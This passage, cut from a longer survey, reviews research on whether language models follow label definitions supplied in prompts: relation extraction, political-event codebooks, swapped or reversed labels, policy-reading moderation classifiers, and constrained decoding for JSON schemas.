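| GDA | Genes and associated diseases | 1 | 53.3 | 47.3 |
| CDR | Chemicals and the diseases they induce | 1 | 45.3 | 43.7 |
| DDI | Interactions between drugs | 4 | 30.4 | 35.8 |
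| ChemProt | Effects of chemicals on proteins and genes | 5 | 24.3 | 26.5 |
| BioRED | Links among genes, variants, chemicals and diseases | 8 | 9.1 | 23.2 |

DCE also has labels for other combinations and for drugs that patients did not take together, but the scores here count only the beneficial combinations.

Both models did much worse on the datasets with four or more relation types. Brokman and colleagues found that the models rarely confused the types when they had the entities right. The main problems were that they found too few relations when a text contained many, as BioRED abstracts can (some have more than 90), and that they often got the boundaries of an entity wrong. For example, GPT-4-turbo gave a disease as "methamphetamine-induced psychosis" when the annotators had marked only "psychosis". BioRED was an exception because GPT-4-turbo also made obvious mistakes there, including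 relations that stated the opposite of the right one.

The scores are too low in that many of the relations counted as errors looked correct and had been missed by the annotators. They could also be inflated, because all seven datasets were on the web and OpenAI does not disclose whether its training data included them. *Zero-Shot End-to-End Relation Extraction in Chinese* (Du, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly low results for twelve GPT, Gemini and Llama models on a Chinese dataset, DuIE 2.0. The best, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 of 36.7. But the study does not state whether the prompts listed the relation types. If they did not, a model could lose points for describing a correct relation in different words from the dataset's label.

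### Following a codebook for political events

Short label names are especially inadequate when the difference between two relations depends on a rule. Social scientists often write such rules in a codebook, a document that defines each label in a classification task and explains how to handle difficult cases. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can use a codebook to classify political events. The model receives a news text with a source and a target marked, and must choose one of 15 labels for what the source did to the target.

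In their main example, the source is the Algerian activist Salaheddine Sidhoum and the target is the Algerian security forces:

| What Sidhoum did | Label |
|---|---|
| Announced that he would begin a hunger strike against abuses | THREATEN |
| Staged the hunger strike | PROTEST |
| Ended it after negotiations | YIELD |

The actors and the hunger strike are the same each time, so a model that relies on the words "hunger strike" will miss two of the three labels. The same applies to aid, which the codebook classifies as AGREE when promised, AID when delivered and SANCTION when halted.

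He and colleagues tested four small open models on 1,033 examples and gave them three levels of guidance. The lowest was a list of label names. The compact codebook added short definitions and sorted the labels into four broad groups. The enriched codebook also had examples and rules for labels that are easy to confuse. One rule, for instance, puts peacekeepers sent to help under AID instead of MOBILIZE. Since it includes examples, the enriched version is not strictly zero-shot. The scores are macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

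| Model | Names only | Compact codebook | Enriched codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | 0.520 | 0.636 | 0.718 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.504 | 0.579 | 0.610 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.409 | 0.555 | 0.617 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.395 | 0.526 | 0.587 |
| Mean | 0.457 | 0.574 | 0.633 |

Both steps helped all four models, although Qwen2.5's gain from the enriched codebook was barely distinguishable from zero. They helped mostly with fine distinctions. When He and colleagues scored only whether an event was cooperation or conflict, the mean rose only slightly, from 0.893 to 0.914. They did not test the examples and rules separately, so it is unclear which helped more.

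An older system still did much better, at 0.824. It combines a decision tree with textual entailment, the method that Yin and colleagues applied to topics and emotions. For example, if students say they will stage demonstrations to demand reforms, the system first compares the text with hypotheses in the past tense and keeps REQUEST and PROTEST as candidates. It then adds future versions of both, finds that a future protest fits, and converts this to THREATEN. The tree's designers had already worked out how to apply the codebook's rules, so the entailment model only had to make simple judgements, whereas the language models had to apply the rules themselves.

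To test how firmly the answers depended on the rules, He and colleagues reversed the order of the codebook's entries and reran 312 examples. The labels and definitions were the same, so no answer should have changed. On average, 25.5% of a model's answers changed with the compact codebook and 21.2% with the enriched one. Random sampling cannot explain these changes, because the models always chose the most probable next token.

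Accuracy with the enriched codebook barely changed, going from 0.619 to 0.625. Changes for the better and for the worse must have nearly cancelled out, so at most about 10% of all answers went from right to wrong. Someone looking only at accuracy would miss the problem. Researchers use these labels as data about individual events, and about one record in five would depend on the arbitrary order of the definitions. He and colleagues did not run the same test on human coders, so it is not known how much less their answers would change. The result also does not show how larger models would behave.

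He and colleagues also replaced the label names with neutral ones or swapped them between definitions. With the enriched codebook, swapping reduced a weighted F1 score to 0.081. However, the prompts still contained some of the original names, both in the general instructions and in definitions that referred to other labels. Under the general instructions, for example, a "protest to request" still counted as PROTEST, even though that name now belonged to a different definition. Because the prompts contained contradictory rules, the low score does not show that the models were relying on the usual meanings of the names.

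## Do models apply the definition they are given or the usual meaning of the label?

BFRS, a codebook for political violence in Pakistan, generally reserves "riot" for clashes that do not involve the police or other state forces. If a mob beats up police officers who have raided a gambling den, BFRS therefore classifies the event as a violent political demonstration, though many people would call it a riot. A model that answers "riot" has probably used the everyday meaning of the label rather than the definition in its prompt.

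Most texts get the same label under the given definition and the label's usual meaning, so a correct answer does not reveal which one the model used. For example, a fight between two rival student groups is a riot under both the codebook and everyday usage. A model can also score well without seeing any definitions. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues found in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) that Llama-3.3-70B had a weighted F1 of 0.66 on a dataset of US protests with the label names alone and 0.65 with the full codebook. Weighted F1 averages the labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is.

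The difference matters because researchers often need to define a label in their own way. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares the definitions of "protest" in four codebooks. ACLED, a database of armed conflict, requires at least three participants and excludes events where the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), which records protests in the United States, has no minimum size and includes violent ones. A report of angry young people smashing shop windows would therefore get different labels from different projects, and a model that always applied the same definition of "protest" would mislabel it for at least one of them.

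To find out what a model relies on, researchers change the names so that they no longer point to the right answer:

| Change to the prompt | Example | Answer that follows the prompt | Answer from the usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | The definition of a riot is labelled LABEL_1 | LABEL_1 | None, since the name has no meaning |
| Swapped definitions | The definition of a riot is labelled ASSASSINATION | ASSASSINATION | RIOT |
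| Reversed output words | The model must output "negative" for a favourable film review | negative | positive |

### Reversing the output words

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, varied only the verbalizer, which maps each category to the word a model has to output. They took 100 examples from each of nine two-category datasets and wrote instructions with three kinds of verbalizer. Natural verbalizers used words such as "positive" and "negative" in their usual sense, or "1" and "0". Neutral verbalizers used unrelated words, such as "lake" and "river", and unnatural verbalizers reversed the natural pairs.

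The strongest models of the time, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, did almost as well with neutral words as with natural ones. Smaller models did worse with neutral words. All models had more trouble with reversed words. Among these, the largest models in each family did worst with reversed category names, better with a reversed "yes" and "no", and best with a reversed "1" and "0". With reversed category names, ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged about 50%, the same as random guessing.

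The average near 50% came from combining tasks where the models followed the instruction with tasks where they did almost the exact opposite, not from guessing. On film reviews, reversing the category names raised ChatGPT's accuracy by about one point and lowered GPT-4's by five. On SICK, an entailment dataset, accuracy fell by 96 points for ChatGPT and 99 for GPT-4. With only two possible answers, an accuracy near zero means that the model recognised the category almost every time and then gave its usual name.

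Li and colleagues suggest that entailment requires more reasoning, which leaves the models less capacity for the reversal. Asking the models to think step by step helped greatly on entailment, and both then beat random guessing on average, but ChatGPT still scored 16.8 points lower than with natural names, and GPT-4 24.3 points lower. The tests used the March 2023 versions, so the results cannot be used to judge current models.

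### Testing whole codebooks

A real codebook has many labels, and its definitions include exceptions. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, prepared three for language models: BFRS, the CCC codebook, and the codebook of the Manifesto Project, which classifies sentences from party manifestos by policy. They tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on BFRS, and both models did worse when either the labels had neutral names or the definitions were swapped.

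Another of their tests adds an arbitrary exception. The codebook says that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and a sentence supporting elephants is added to the document. To pass, a model must reject the label when both additions are present and keep it when only one or neither is. Both models did poorly. The test is useful because models cannot have learned the rule in pretraining and the exception does not make the codebook contradict itself.

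Mistral-7B also failed to apply exceptions that were in the original codebooks. The Manifesto codebook excludes education from the label for support of the welfare state, but the model gave that label to a sentence in favour of education funding. For a news report that matched the definition of a demonstration, it chose "rally", apparently because that word was in the first sentence. After Halterman and Keith had reduced the BFRS codebook to label names and short definitions, removing the definitions as well raised the model's score.

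### Counting which meaning the model used

A lower score after a swap shows that the names matter, but it does not show what the model did instead. Mishra and colleagues therefore sorted every answer by the meaning it matched:

1. The codebook consists of label names *ℓⱼ*, each with a definition *dⱼ*.
2. A random rearrangement π moves every definition to a different name, so *dⱼ* now appears under *ℓ*_π(*j*).
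3. The model classifies a text that human coders had placed in category *j*.
4. The answer counts as Definition if it is *ℓ*_π(*j*), Original if it is *ℓⱼ*, Other if it is another label from the list, and Invalid if it is not on the list.

In one example, the label "assassination" has the definition of a riot. For the fight between student groups, the answer "assassination" then counts as Definition, "riot" as Original and "terrorism" as Other.

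The table shows Mistral-7B's results in percent, averaged over ten rearrangements of 1,000 documents per dataset. Uniform guessing would match the new label and the old one equally often, at the rate in the second column.

| Dataset and number of labels | Uniform guessing | Definition | Original | Other | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC, 8 | 12.5 | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 |
| BFRS, 12 | 8.3 | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 |
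| Manifesto, 49 | 2.0 | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 |

Mistral-7B gave the Original answer more often than the Definition answer on all three datasets, and it gave the Definition answer about as often as it would have by guessing. It applied the intact codebooks much better, with a weighted F1 of 0.64 on CCC, 0.55 on BFRS and 0.42 on Manifesto.

The moved definitions had some effect. Since they were rearranged at random, a model that ignored them would give the newly assigned label no more often than any other wrong label. That is about 6% on CCC, 7% on BFRS and 1% on Manifesto, and the actual shares were 1.7 to 2.5 times as high.

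Uniform guessing is too low a baseline for the Original answers. Halterman and Keith published the weighted F1 of always choosing the most common label, which implies that this label covers about 65% of the CCC documents and 33% of those in BFRS. Only five of the eight CCC labels occur in the data. A model could therefore reach 55.80% on CCC by favouring one common label, without matching each event to its usual label. A fixed preference is a less likely explanation on Manifesto, where no single label is so common. Whether the model favoured one label or relied on the labels' usual meanings, it did not adopt the new definitions.

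Mishra and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B, but only on 200 documents per dataset and with one rearrangement. In that test, it followed the new definitions more often than Mistral-7B on CCC (a Definition share of 24.5% vs 16.5%) and BFRS (24.5% vs 6.0%), but less often on Manifesto (0% vs 3.0%). Its Original share was higher than Mistral's on all three datasets, at 57.0% vs 56.0% on CCC, 45.0% vs 15.5% on BFRS, and 49.5% vs 28.5% on Manifesto. A single rearrangement is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because Mistral's Definition share on BFRS had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across rearrangements.

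### Fine-tuning and labelled examples

Halterman and Keith raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on BFRS from 0.53 to 0.82 by fine-tuning it on labelled documents, with the codebook in every prompt. The model may have learned to use the codebook, or it may have learned how the human coders usually label such texts.

The audit supports the second explanation. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset and repeated the test with the same rearrangements. The share of Original answers rose in all six cases, by between 4.6 and 29.4 points. The share of Definition answers fell on CCC for both models, did not change reliably in three other cases, and rose only for Llama on Manifesto, by two points. Scores with the intact codebook improved every time, so those scores alone would have suggested that the models had become better annotators. Likewise, in the Sokoban experiment,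 models fine-tuned on a fixed prompt came to ignore the part that never changed.

Labelled examples in the prompt had much more influence than definitions. Mishra and colleagues gave the models the 8 to 20 training texts most similar to the text being classified, with their labels. When they moved every definition to a new label name but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral-7B's weighted F1 against the new labels was about 0.02. When they relabelled the examples to match the moved definitions, the score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset.

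Much of this may come from copying labels. With the intact codebook, a vote among the retrieved labels, without a language model, recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B gained from examples on Manifesto and BFRS. A researcher who revises a definition but keeps the old examples may therefore still get the old classification.

### Why a lower score does not show that the model followed the swap

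Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that performance drops when the definitions are swapped, and they conclude that models rely heavily on the definitions provided. However, they also report that models often default to what they learned in training. They tested GPT-4, LLaMA-3, Phi-3 and Mistral-7B with every possible arrangement of names and definitions. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the correct labels and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

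On e-SNLI, an entailment dataset with three labels, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the right definitions and averaged 0.74 over the five wrong arrangements. These scores compare its answers with the original labels, so a model that ignored the definitions would have stayed at 0.83. The score of a model that followed them completely can be worked out:

- In three of the wrong arrangements, one label keeps its own definition and the other two trade places. With equally common labels, a perfect follower would match the original label a third of the time, which gives a coefficient of 0.
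- In the other two, every definition moves. A perfect follower would never match the original label, which gives −0.5.
- The average is (3 × 0 + 2 × −0.5) / 5 = −0.2. For a model that is as imperfect as GPT-4 to begin with, it is about −0.17.

GPT-4's score fell by 0.09, but following the given definitions completely would have lowered it by about 1.0. On this dataset, the result is therefore much stronger evidence that GPT-4 kept the labels' usual meanings than that it applied the definitions.

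The falls were proportionally larger on specialised data. GPT-4's score fell from 0.42 to 0.27 on hate speech and from 0.35 to 0.17 on posts about mental health. The model may have followed the new definitions, or the contradictory prompts may have made its answers worse in general. Mohammadi and colleagues did not count the answers that matched the new definitions, so we cannot tell from their scores which explanation is right. The audit by Mishra and colleagues shows that the second is a real possibility. On BFRS, Mistral-7B's agreement with the original labels dropped to 21%, but only 13% of its answers matched the new definitions, and most matched neither.

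### Definitions that are wrong but plausible

A swapped codebook is an extreme case. More often, a definition is reasonable but was written for a different project. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested this on five datasets of toxic language by giving nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, either the dataset's own definition or one written for a related purpose. For example, a definition of hate speech covers only attacks on people for traits such as race or religion, while a definition of toxicity in gaming covers any disruptive behaviour.

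The definitions affected the models' labels. The share of texts the models labelled toxic was 7 and 12 percentage points too low with the two narrow definitions of hate speech, and 13 points too high with the gaming definition. Their stated confidence hardly changed, averaging between 85% and 91% with every definition, right or wrong. This is not necessarily a fault in the models. Casanova and colleagues point out that the confidence may refer to how well a text fits the definition provided, and the model is not told that the user meant another one. Either way, a user cannot detect an unsuitable definition by looking for low confidence.

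The right definition did not help much either. Average accuracy was 80.3% with only the name of the task, 82.0% with the dataset's own definition, and 82.6% with one of the definitions of hate speech. Casanova and colleagues also report that further instructions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made with the task name alone, and only 20.8% of those where the model had stated a confidence above 90%.

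The 34.8% is hard to interpret because the average seems to include results from some prompts with wrong definitions. Each model made about 1,000 errors on the 5,000 texts, but the published totals are about eight times as high, so each error seems to have been counted under eight prompts. Only five of the prompts contained correct guidance and no wrong definition. In a separate test, a series of three prompts added examples, the right definition and a request to reconsider, and corrected 18.7% of errors.

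Some of the remaining answers counted as errors may also be correct. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) reviewed cases where Llama-3.3-70B disagreed with human coders. They found that nearly identical reports in BFRS of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different labels, so no definition could make a model match both.

Casanova and colleagues found their best evidence that usual meanings influence models by asking each model to explain what makes content toxic and measuring how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41. The correlation was still positive when the definition was in the prompt. If the models had simply applied the definition they were given, their prior ideas should have made little difference. The evidence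 is correlational, and all of these datasets concern one subject, although a small test on irony and subjectivity gave a similar result.

### Is keeping the usual meaning sometimes the sensible reading?

If an entry headed "assassination" describes a clash between crowds, a careful human coder would probably conclude that someone had mixed up the rows, and might ask about it or quietly use the names in their normal sense. A model that does the same is making a reasonable guess about what the user wants, but an audit would count this as a failure to apply the definition. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4 plainly false definitions of the entailment labels, such as defining "contradiction" as a statement that must be true if the premise is true, it declined to answer and pointed out the conflict, which is better for most users than applying the false definitions.

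The codebooks make this reading more likely. Mishra and colleagues moved each entry without changing its text, and the BFRS entries name their own categories. The definition of a riot, for example, begins with "A riot is". After the rearrangement, the prompt would therefore define a riot under another label's heading, and "riot" would still be on the list of answers. The swap test by He and colleagues had a similar flaw.

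This objection is strong, but it does not explain all of the results. A model that assumed a mix-up should have given about as many Original answers as before, but Mistral-7B's answers on BFRS were spread across labels that fitted neither reading. The objection also does not apply to the elephant test, because nothing in that codebook looks like an error. It is weaker against Li and colleagues' instructions, which explicitly stated which word to output for each category. GPT-4 followed these instructions on film reviews but failed to on entailment, although they were equally clear in both cases.

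Neutral label names avoid the problem because they have no usual meaning that could conflict with the definition. Tai and Li replaced the label names in two codebooks with codes such as L001 and ran Llama-3.3-70B again. This made little difference for a codebook on how politicians claim credit for European Union decisions, but the score for the BFRS category "other" was lower without the name.

Tai and Li also revised unclear definitions, which is closer to what researchers do. BFRS defined "other" mainly as whatever did not fit elsewhere. Tai and Li added two conditions for using it and clarified the definition of the neighbouring category, assassination. On 1,045 new documents, the F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. In the European codebook, they removed a conflict over statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do, and macro-F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.68. These gains are modest, but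 the model's answers changed as the new wording required. A model of this size can apparently use a definition that refines the usual meaning of a name, though it often fails to follow one that contradicts it.

### Training on names that keep changing

If models favour the usual meaning because names and definitions almost always agree in training, then breaking that link should help them follow the definition. Agrawal and Ganapathy (2026), in *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding*, tried this by fine-tuning models that take speech as input to classify emotions, banking requests and the function of each utterance in a dialogue. They randomly reassigned names to definitions for every training example, using either meaningless symbols or the real label names in shuffled order. The model had to output whichever name stood next to the right definition,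 so it could learn nothing from the name itself.

They then tested the models on other datasets, first with the usual names and then with swapped definitions. In the swapped test, an answer counted as correct only if it followed the new definition. The table shows macro-F1 for Audio Flamingo 3, which has about 8 billion parameters.

| Names during fine-tuning | Test with usual names | Test with swapped definitions | Share retained |
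|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.630 | 0.105 | 17% |
| Usual names | 0.772 | 0.165 | 21% |
| Random symbols | 0.766 | 0.522 | 68% |
| Shuffled real names | 0.780 | 0.784 | 100% |

The three fine-tuned versions perform alike on an ordinary test but very differently after the swap. The model trained on shuffled names had practised this kind of prompt, though not on these datasets, so its perfect retention is less surprising than the 68% retained by the model trained on symbols, which had never seen a real name attached to the wrong definition.

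Replacing the usual category names with symbols in training helped only when the symbols kept changing, because a model soon memorises a fixed symbol as it would any other name. When Agrawal and Ganapathy gave each category one fixed symbol throughout training, macro-F1 with new symbols was 0.43, about the same as the 0.45 from training on the usual names. When they reassigned the symbols for every example, it was 0.66.

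This may also explain why placeholder names had no significant effect in GoLLIE, the entity recognition model that reads annotation guidelines. Its developers tested it with ordinary type names, which agree with the guidelines. Agrawal and Ganapathy also found little benefit from training on random symbols when they tested with such names, and Qwen2-Audio's score fell from 0.72 to 0.63. Their experiments cover only speech models with up to 13 billion parameters, but they show that models of this size can learn to follow the definition over the label's usual meaning.

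### Frontier models in 2026

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) provides some evidence on frontier models from 2026, which none of the tests so far includes. It uses 1,244 questions, written by people for an earlier project, in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning and the answer depends on it. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%. When the redefinition was removed and the questions were otherwise the same, both used the usual meaning on about 98%, so the definition must have caused the change. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new meaning on only 63.0%.

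The two OpenAI models are therefore far better at applying redefined words than the models of 2023 were at reversing label names, but the tests are not equivalent. Each question put to the OpenAI models openly redefines a word, so the change is clearly deliberate, and the model does not have to track a dozen rearranged definitions at once. The questions also date from 2023 and may have been in the models' training data. Nobody appears to have run an audit like that of Mishra and colleagues on these models.

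Wu and Xiao also wrote questions about an invented trading desk and an invented restaurant group, which gave special meanings to some common words. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 70% correctly without the definitions and 97% with them. When it had to write its own explanation of each term first, it reached only 71%. On questions about real commercial contracts, supplying the definition corrected only about half of the errors. Faulty answer keys, which a model had drafted, may be part of the reason. Two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, and both agreed with the key on only 13.

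A definition can also be missing from the prompt, for instance when a search system retrieves only part of a document. One distribution contract defined "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an appendix, and a separate clause required the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra wrongly answered that the clause covered a similar name that was not on the list, but answered correctly when given the definition. On the invented vocabulary, without definitions, GPT-6-astra was wrong on 36.5% of questions about redefined common words, 12.7% about made-up words and 4.2% about words in their usual sense. Familiar words with special meanings seem to be riskier than unfamiliar words.

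These errors are also hard to detect. For redefined words, DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its wrong answers from its right ones. Asking again often did not help, since the model repeated 41% of its errors on the invented vocabulary in all ten further attempts.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

Content moderation depends on applying the definition provided, because platforms have different rules and often change them. Older moderation models had one set of categories built in, while newer ones take the rules as input. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, as a pair of open-weight reasoning models with 20 and 120 billion parameters that classify content according to a supplied policy. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such classifiers,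 gives these models the policy and the required output format in a developer message, and the conversation to be judged in a user message. It also tests DynaGuard-8B, which receives a numbered list of rules and a transcript, and answers PASS or FAIL.

The rules can be too long to supply in full each time. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges them in a tree that covers subjects such as privacy and cybersecurity. Its model first finds the policy that applies and then judges the content by it. The model chose the right policy in 93.1% of cases and made the right safety judgement in 93.7% of 7,033 cases, taking 58 milliseconds on average.

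As with political codebooks, high accuracy on a safety policy doesn't show that a classifier is applying the definitions it was given. Most safety policies forbid things that a model would call unsafe anyway, so a classifier could score well by relying on its general idea of harm. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) gives a reason for concern. It tests models that choose from a list of options, each with a label and a definition. When the labels contradicted the definitions, accuracy fell by 71 points for LAYA-TD, a model built for such decisions. For ordinary language models that scored the same options, it fell by 55 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 32 for Llama-3.1-8B and 30 for Mistral-7B.

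Contradictory labels are unlikely in a real moderation policy, so a more useful test would change the rules and keep the labels the same. A policy for a medical forum might allow frank descriptions of injuries, and one for a children's site might forbid any mention of alcohol. If a classifier's decisions on the same posts change as each policy requires, it is using the policy. *RePolicy* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter model to select and apply safety policies for AI agents, warns that the model's decisions depend on whether the supplied policies are complete and correct. Organisations that use such a classifier therefore need to test the wording of their policies as well as the model.

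## Can models produce an output structure they know only from the request?

Recent models can usually return data in a structure they know only from the request, if the structure is fairly small. They are less reliable at filling it with the right values. T5 showed the same gap on ZEST in 2020, but its training had included JSON answers. Most newer tests give a general model a schema with the request, and the model has to fill it in without training on that schema.

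### What a schema requires

JSON stores data as named fields, such as `"hike": "Alder Falls"`. A value can be text, a number, true or false, a list, or another group of fields, so records can contain other records. JSON Schema is a language for describing what a JSON record must look like. This schema describes a hike:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["hike", "length_km", "wheelchair_accessible"],
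  "properties": {
    "hike": {"type": "string"},
    "length_km": {"type": "number"},
    "wheelchair_accessible": {"type": "boolean"}
  }
}
```

The record must be an object (a group of named fields), and all three fields are required. The name is text (a "string"), the length is a number, and accessibility is true or false (a "boolean"). Other keywords can limit the length of a list or require text to match a pattern.

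Suppose a guidebook states that the trail to Alder Falls is 3 km long and too steep for wheelchairs. A model's answer has to parse, which means that a program can read it as JSON. It also has to fit the schema, and its values have to be right:

| Answer | Parses | Fits the schema | Values are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"hike": "Alder Falls", "length_km": 3, "wheelchair_accessible": false,}` | No, because of the last comma | – | – |
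| `{"hike": "Alder Falls", "length_km": "3 km", "wheelchair_accessible": false}` | Yes | No, the length is text | – |
| `{"hike": "Alder Falls", "length_km": 3, "wheelchair_accessible": true}` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `{"hike": "Alder Falls", "length_km": 3, "wheelchair_accessible": false}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two checks test schema compliance, and the third tests value accuracy. Software can test compliance without a reference answer, but that test can't detect the error in the third row, which would send a wheelchair user up a steep trail.

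### How constrained decoding enforces a schema

A developer can put the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. Constrained decoding instead controls which tokens the model can output:

1. A program converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that can generate every permitted output. In the conversion that *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes, an object with fixed fields becomes a chain of rules, a list of variable length becomes a rule that can repeat, and a choice between types becomes a set of alternative rules.
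2. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, as usual.
3. A parser compares the text so far with the grammar and returns the tokens that may follow.
4. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
5. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then picks a token. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the record is complete.

Suppose the model is about to generate the value of "wheelchair_accessible" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to `"no"`, 0.3 to `false` and 0.1 to `true`. The schema allows only `false` and `true`, so rescaling gives `false` a probability of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and `true` a probability of 0.25.

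Grammar-constrained decoding requires access to the model's probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) therefore ruled it out for services such as OpenAI's, which did not provide them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now run constrained decoding themselves when a customer sends a schema, as Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) explain in *ExtractBench*. According to its own description, quoted in the forum post *Structured Outputs Deep-dive*, OpenAI first converts the schema into a grammar.

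The extra computation can slow generation down, but enforcing a schema can also save time. Where the schema allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next required field, the program can insert it without running the model. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B with simple schemas for function calls. The model took 15.4 milliseconds per token on its own, 6.4 with a tool called Guidance, and 30.3 with another called Outlines. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each grammar.

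### How blocking tokens distorts a model's choices

Constrained decoding blocks a token only if no valid output could follow it. It takes no account of how likely a valid output is after each of the tokens that remain. Suppose a model is choosing between tokens A and B, and both can lead to valid outputs:

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of then finishing with a valid output | Probability of both | True share of valid outputs | Share with constrained decoding |
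|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 86% | 40% |

If the model wrote freely and a program discarded the invalid outputs, only 14% (0.06 / 0.42) of the remaining outputs would start with A. Constrained decoding allows both first tokens, so 60% of its outputs start with A. It then forces the model to complete them in a valid form that the model would rarely have written freely.

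Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, express the undistorted probability of the next token *w* as

*Q*(*w* | text so far) ∝ *P*(*w* | text so far) × *c*(text so far, *w*)

Here *P* is the model's own probability, and *c* is the chance that the model would finish with a valid output if it continued from *w* without constraints. Constrained decoding replaces *c* with 1 if any valid ending exists and with 0 otherwise.

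When asked for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, Mixtral-8x7B produced one about 90% of the time without constraints. The share fell to 30% under a grammar that allows any five-digit string starting with 1, but only 00000 among strings starting with 0. Mixtral chose each first digit about half the time, and once it had chosen 0, the grammar forced it to write four more zeros.

That trap explains only part of the fall, since about half of the strings still started with 1 and could have ended in 1. Another likely cause is that the prompt did not mention the five-digit limit, so the model could not tell which digit would be last. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) isolates the effect of the trap by assuming that the model has no preference between digits. 00000 is one of 17 valid strings, so it should appear about 6% of the time, but constrained decoding produces it half the time.

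These grammars were designed to show the problem. A model with the schema in its prompt will usually finish with a valid output whichever permitted token comes next, so *c* will be close to 1 for every permitted token. If *c* were 0.97 for A and 1 for B, A's true share would be 59.3%, and constrained decoding would give it 60%. Keeping this difference small is a good reason to include the schema in the prompt even when a program enforces it.

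An experiment in *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) supports this advice. In it, 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters extracted data from 995 emails, a total of 21,890 attempts. When a program enforced the schema but the prompt did not describe it, the models got 6,129 records completely right. When the prompt also contained the schema and an example, they got 7,646 right. The second result is not strictly zero-shot because of the example, which may account for some of the gain.

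Removing the distortion completely takes a lot of computation. Generating without the grammar and discarding invalid outputs gives the right proportions, but may take a huge number of attempts. Park and colleagues' method estimates *c* from earlier outputs and improves the estimate with each new one. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), this method can take thousands of samples to start converging. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead changes the model by reinforcement learning. The grammar constrains the model's output during training, and the model receives its reward for the whole output, so it can learn to avoid first steps that lead to poor endings.

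### Which schemas the tools support

Real schemas use many keywords, and tools differ in how many of them they can turn into a grammar. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from sources such as GitHub, the Washington Post and the configuration files of Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers. They counted a schema as covered if the tool accepted it and the resulting output complied with it. The open tools all controlled Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, while OpenAI's tool ran with OpenAI's own model. The prompts contained two examples. The table shows coverage in percent:

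| Schemas | Llama alone | Guidance | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 95 | 89 |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65 | 86 | 75 | 79 | 59 | 29 |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38 | 69 | 57 | 52 | 29 | 12 |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13 | 41 | 39 | 28 | 3 | 9 |

All the tools worked well on simple function calls, but none covered even half of the largest schemas. Outlines did worse than Llama alone on all three GitHub sets, mainly because it often exceeded the 40-second time limit. OpenAI's figures were low because its service refused most of the GitHub schemas. When it accepted one, at least 92% of its outputs complied. Google's Gemini service covered 86% of the function calls and 7% of the smaller GitHub schemas. These figures date from January 2025, and the tools may have improved since.

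A tool may accept a schema without enforcing all of it. Geng and colleagues ran the four open tools on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories. A tool is under-constrained if it permits an output that the schema forbids, and over-constrained if it blocks one that the schema allows. XGrammar was under-constrained at least once in 38 categories and Guidance in only one. But XGrammar failed to process schemas in only three categories, compared with 25 for Guidance. XGrammar accepts more schemas but relies more on the model to follow them. Guidance performed best overall, though the benchmark is hosted in the code repository of the group that develops Guidance.

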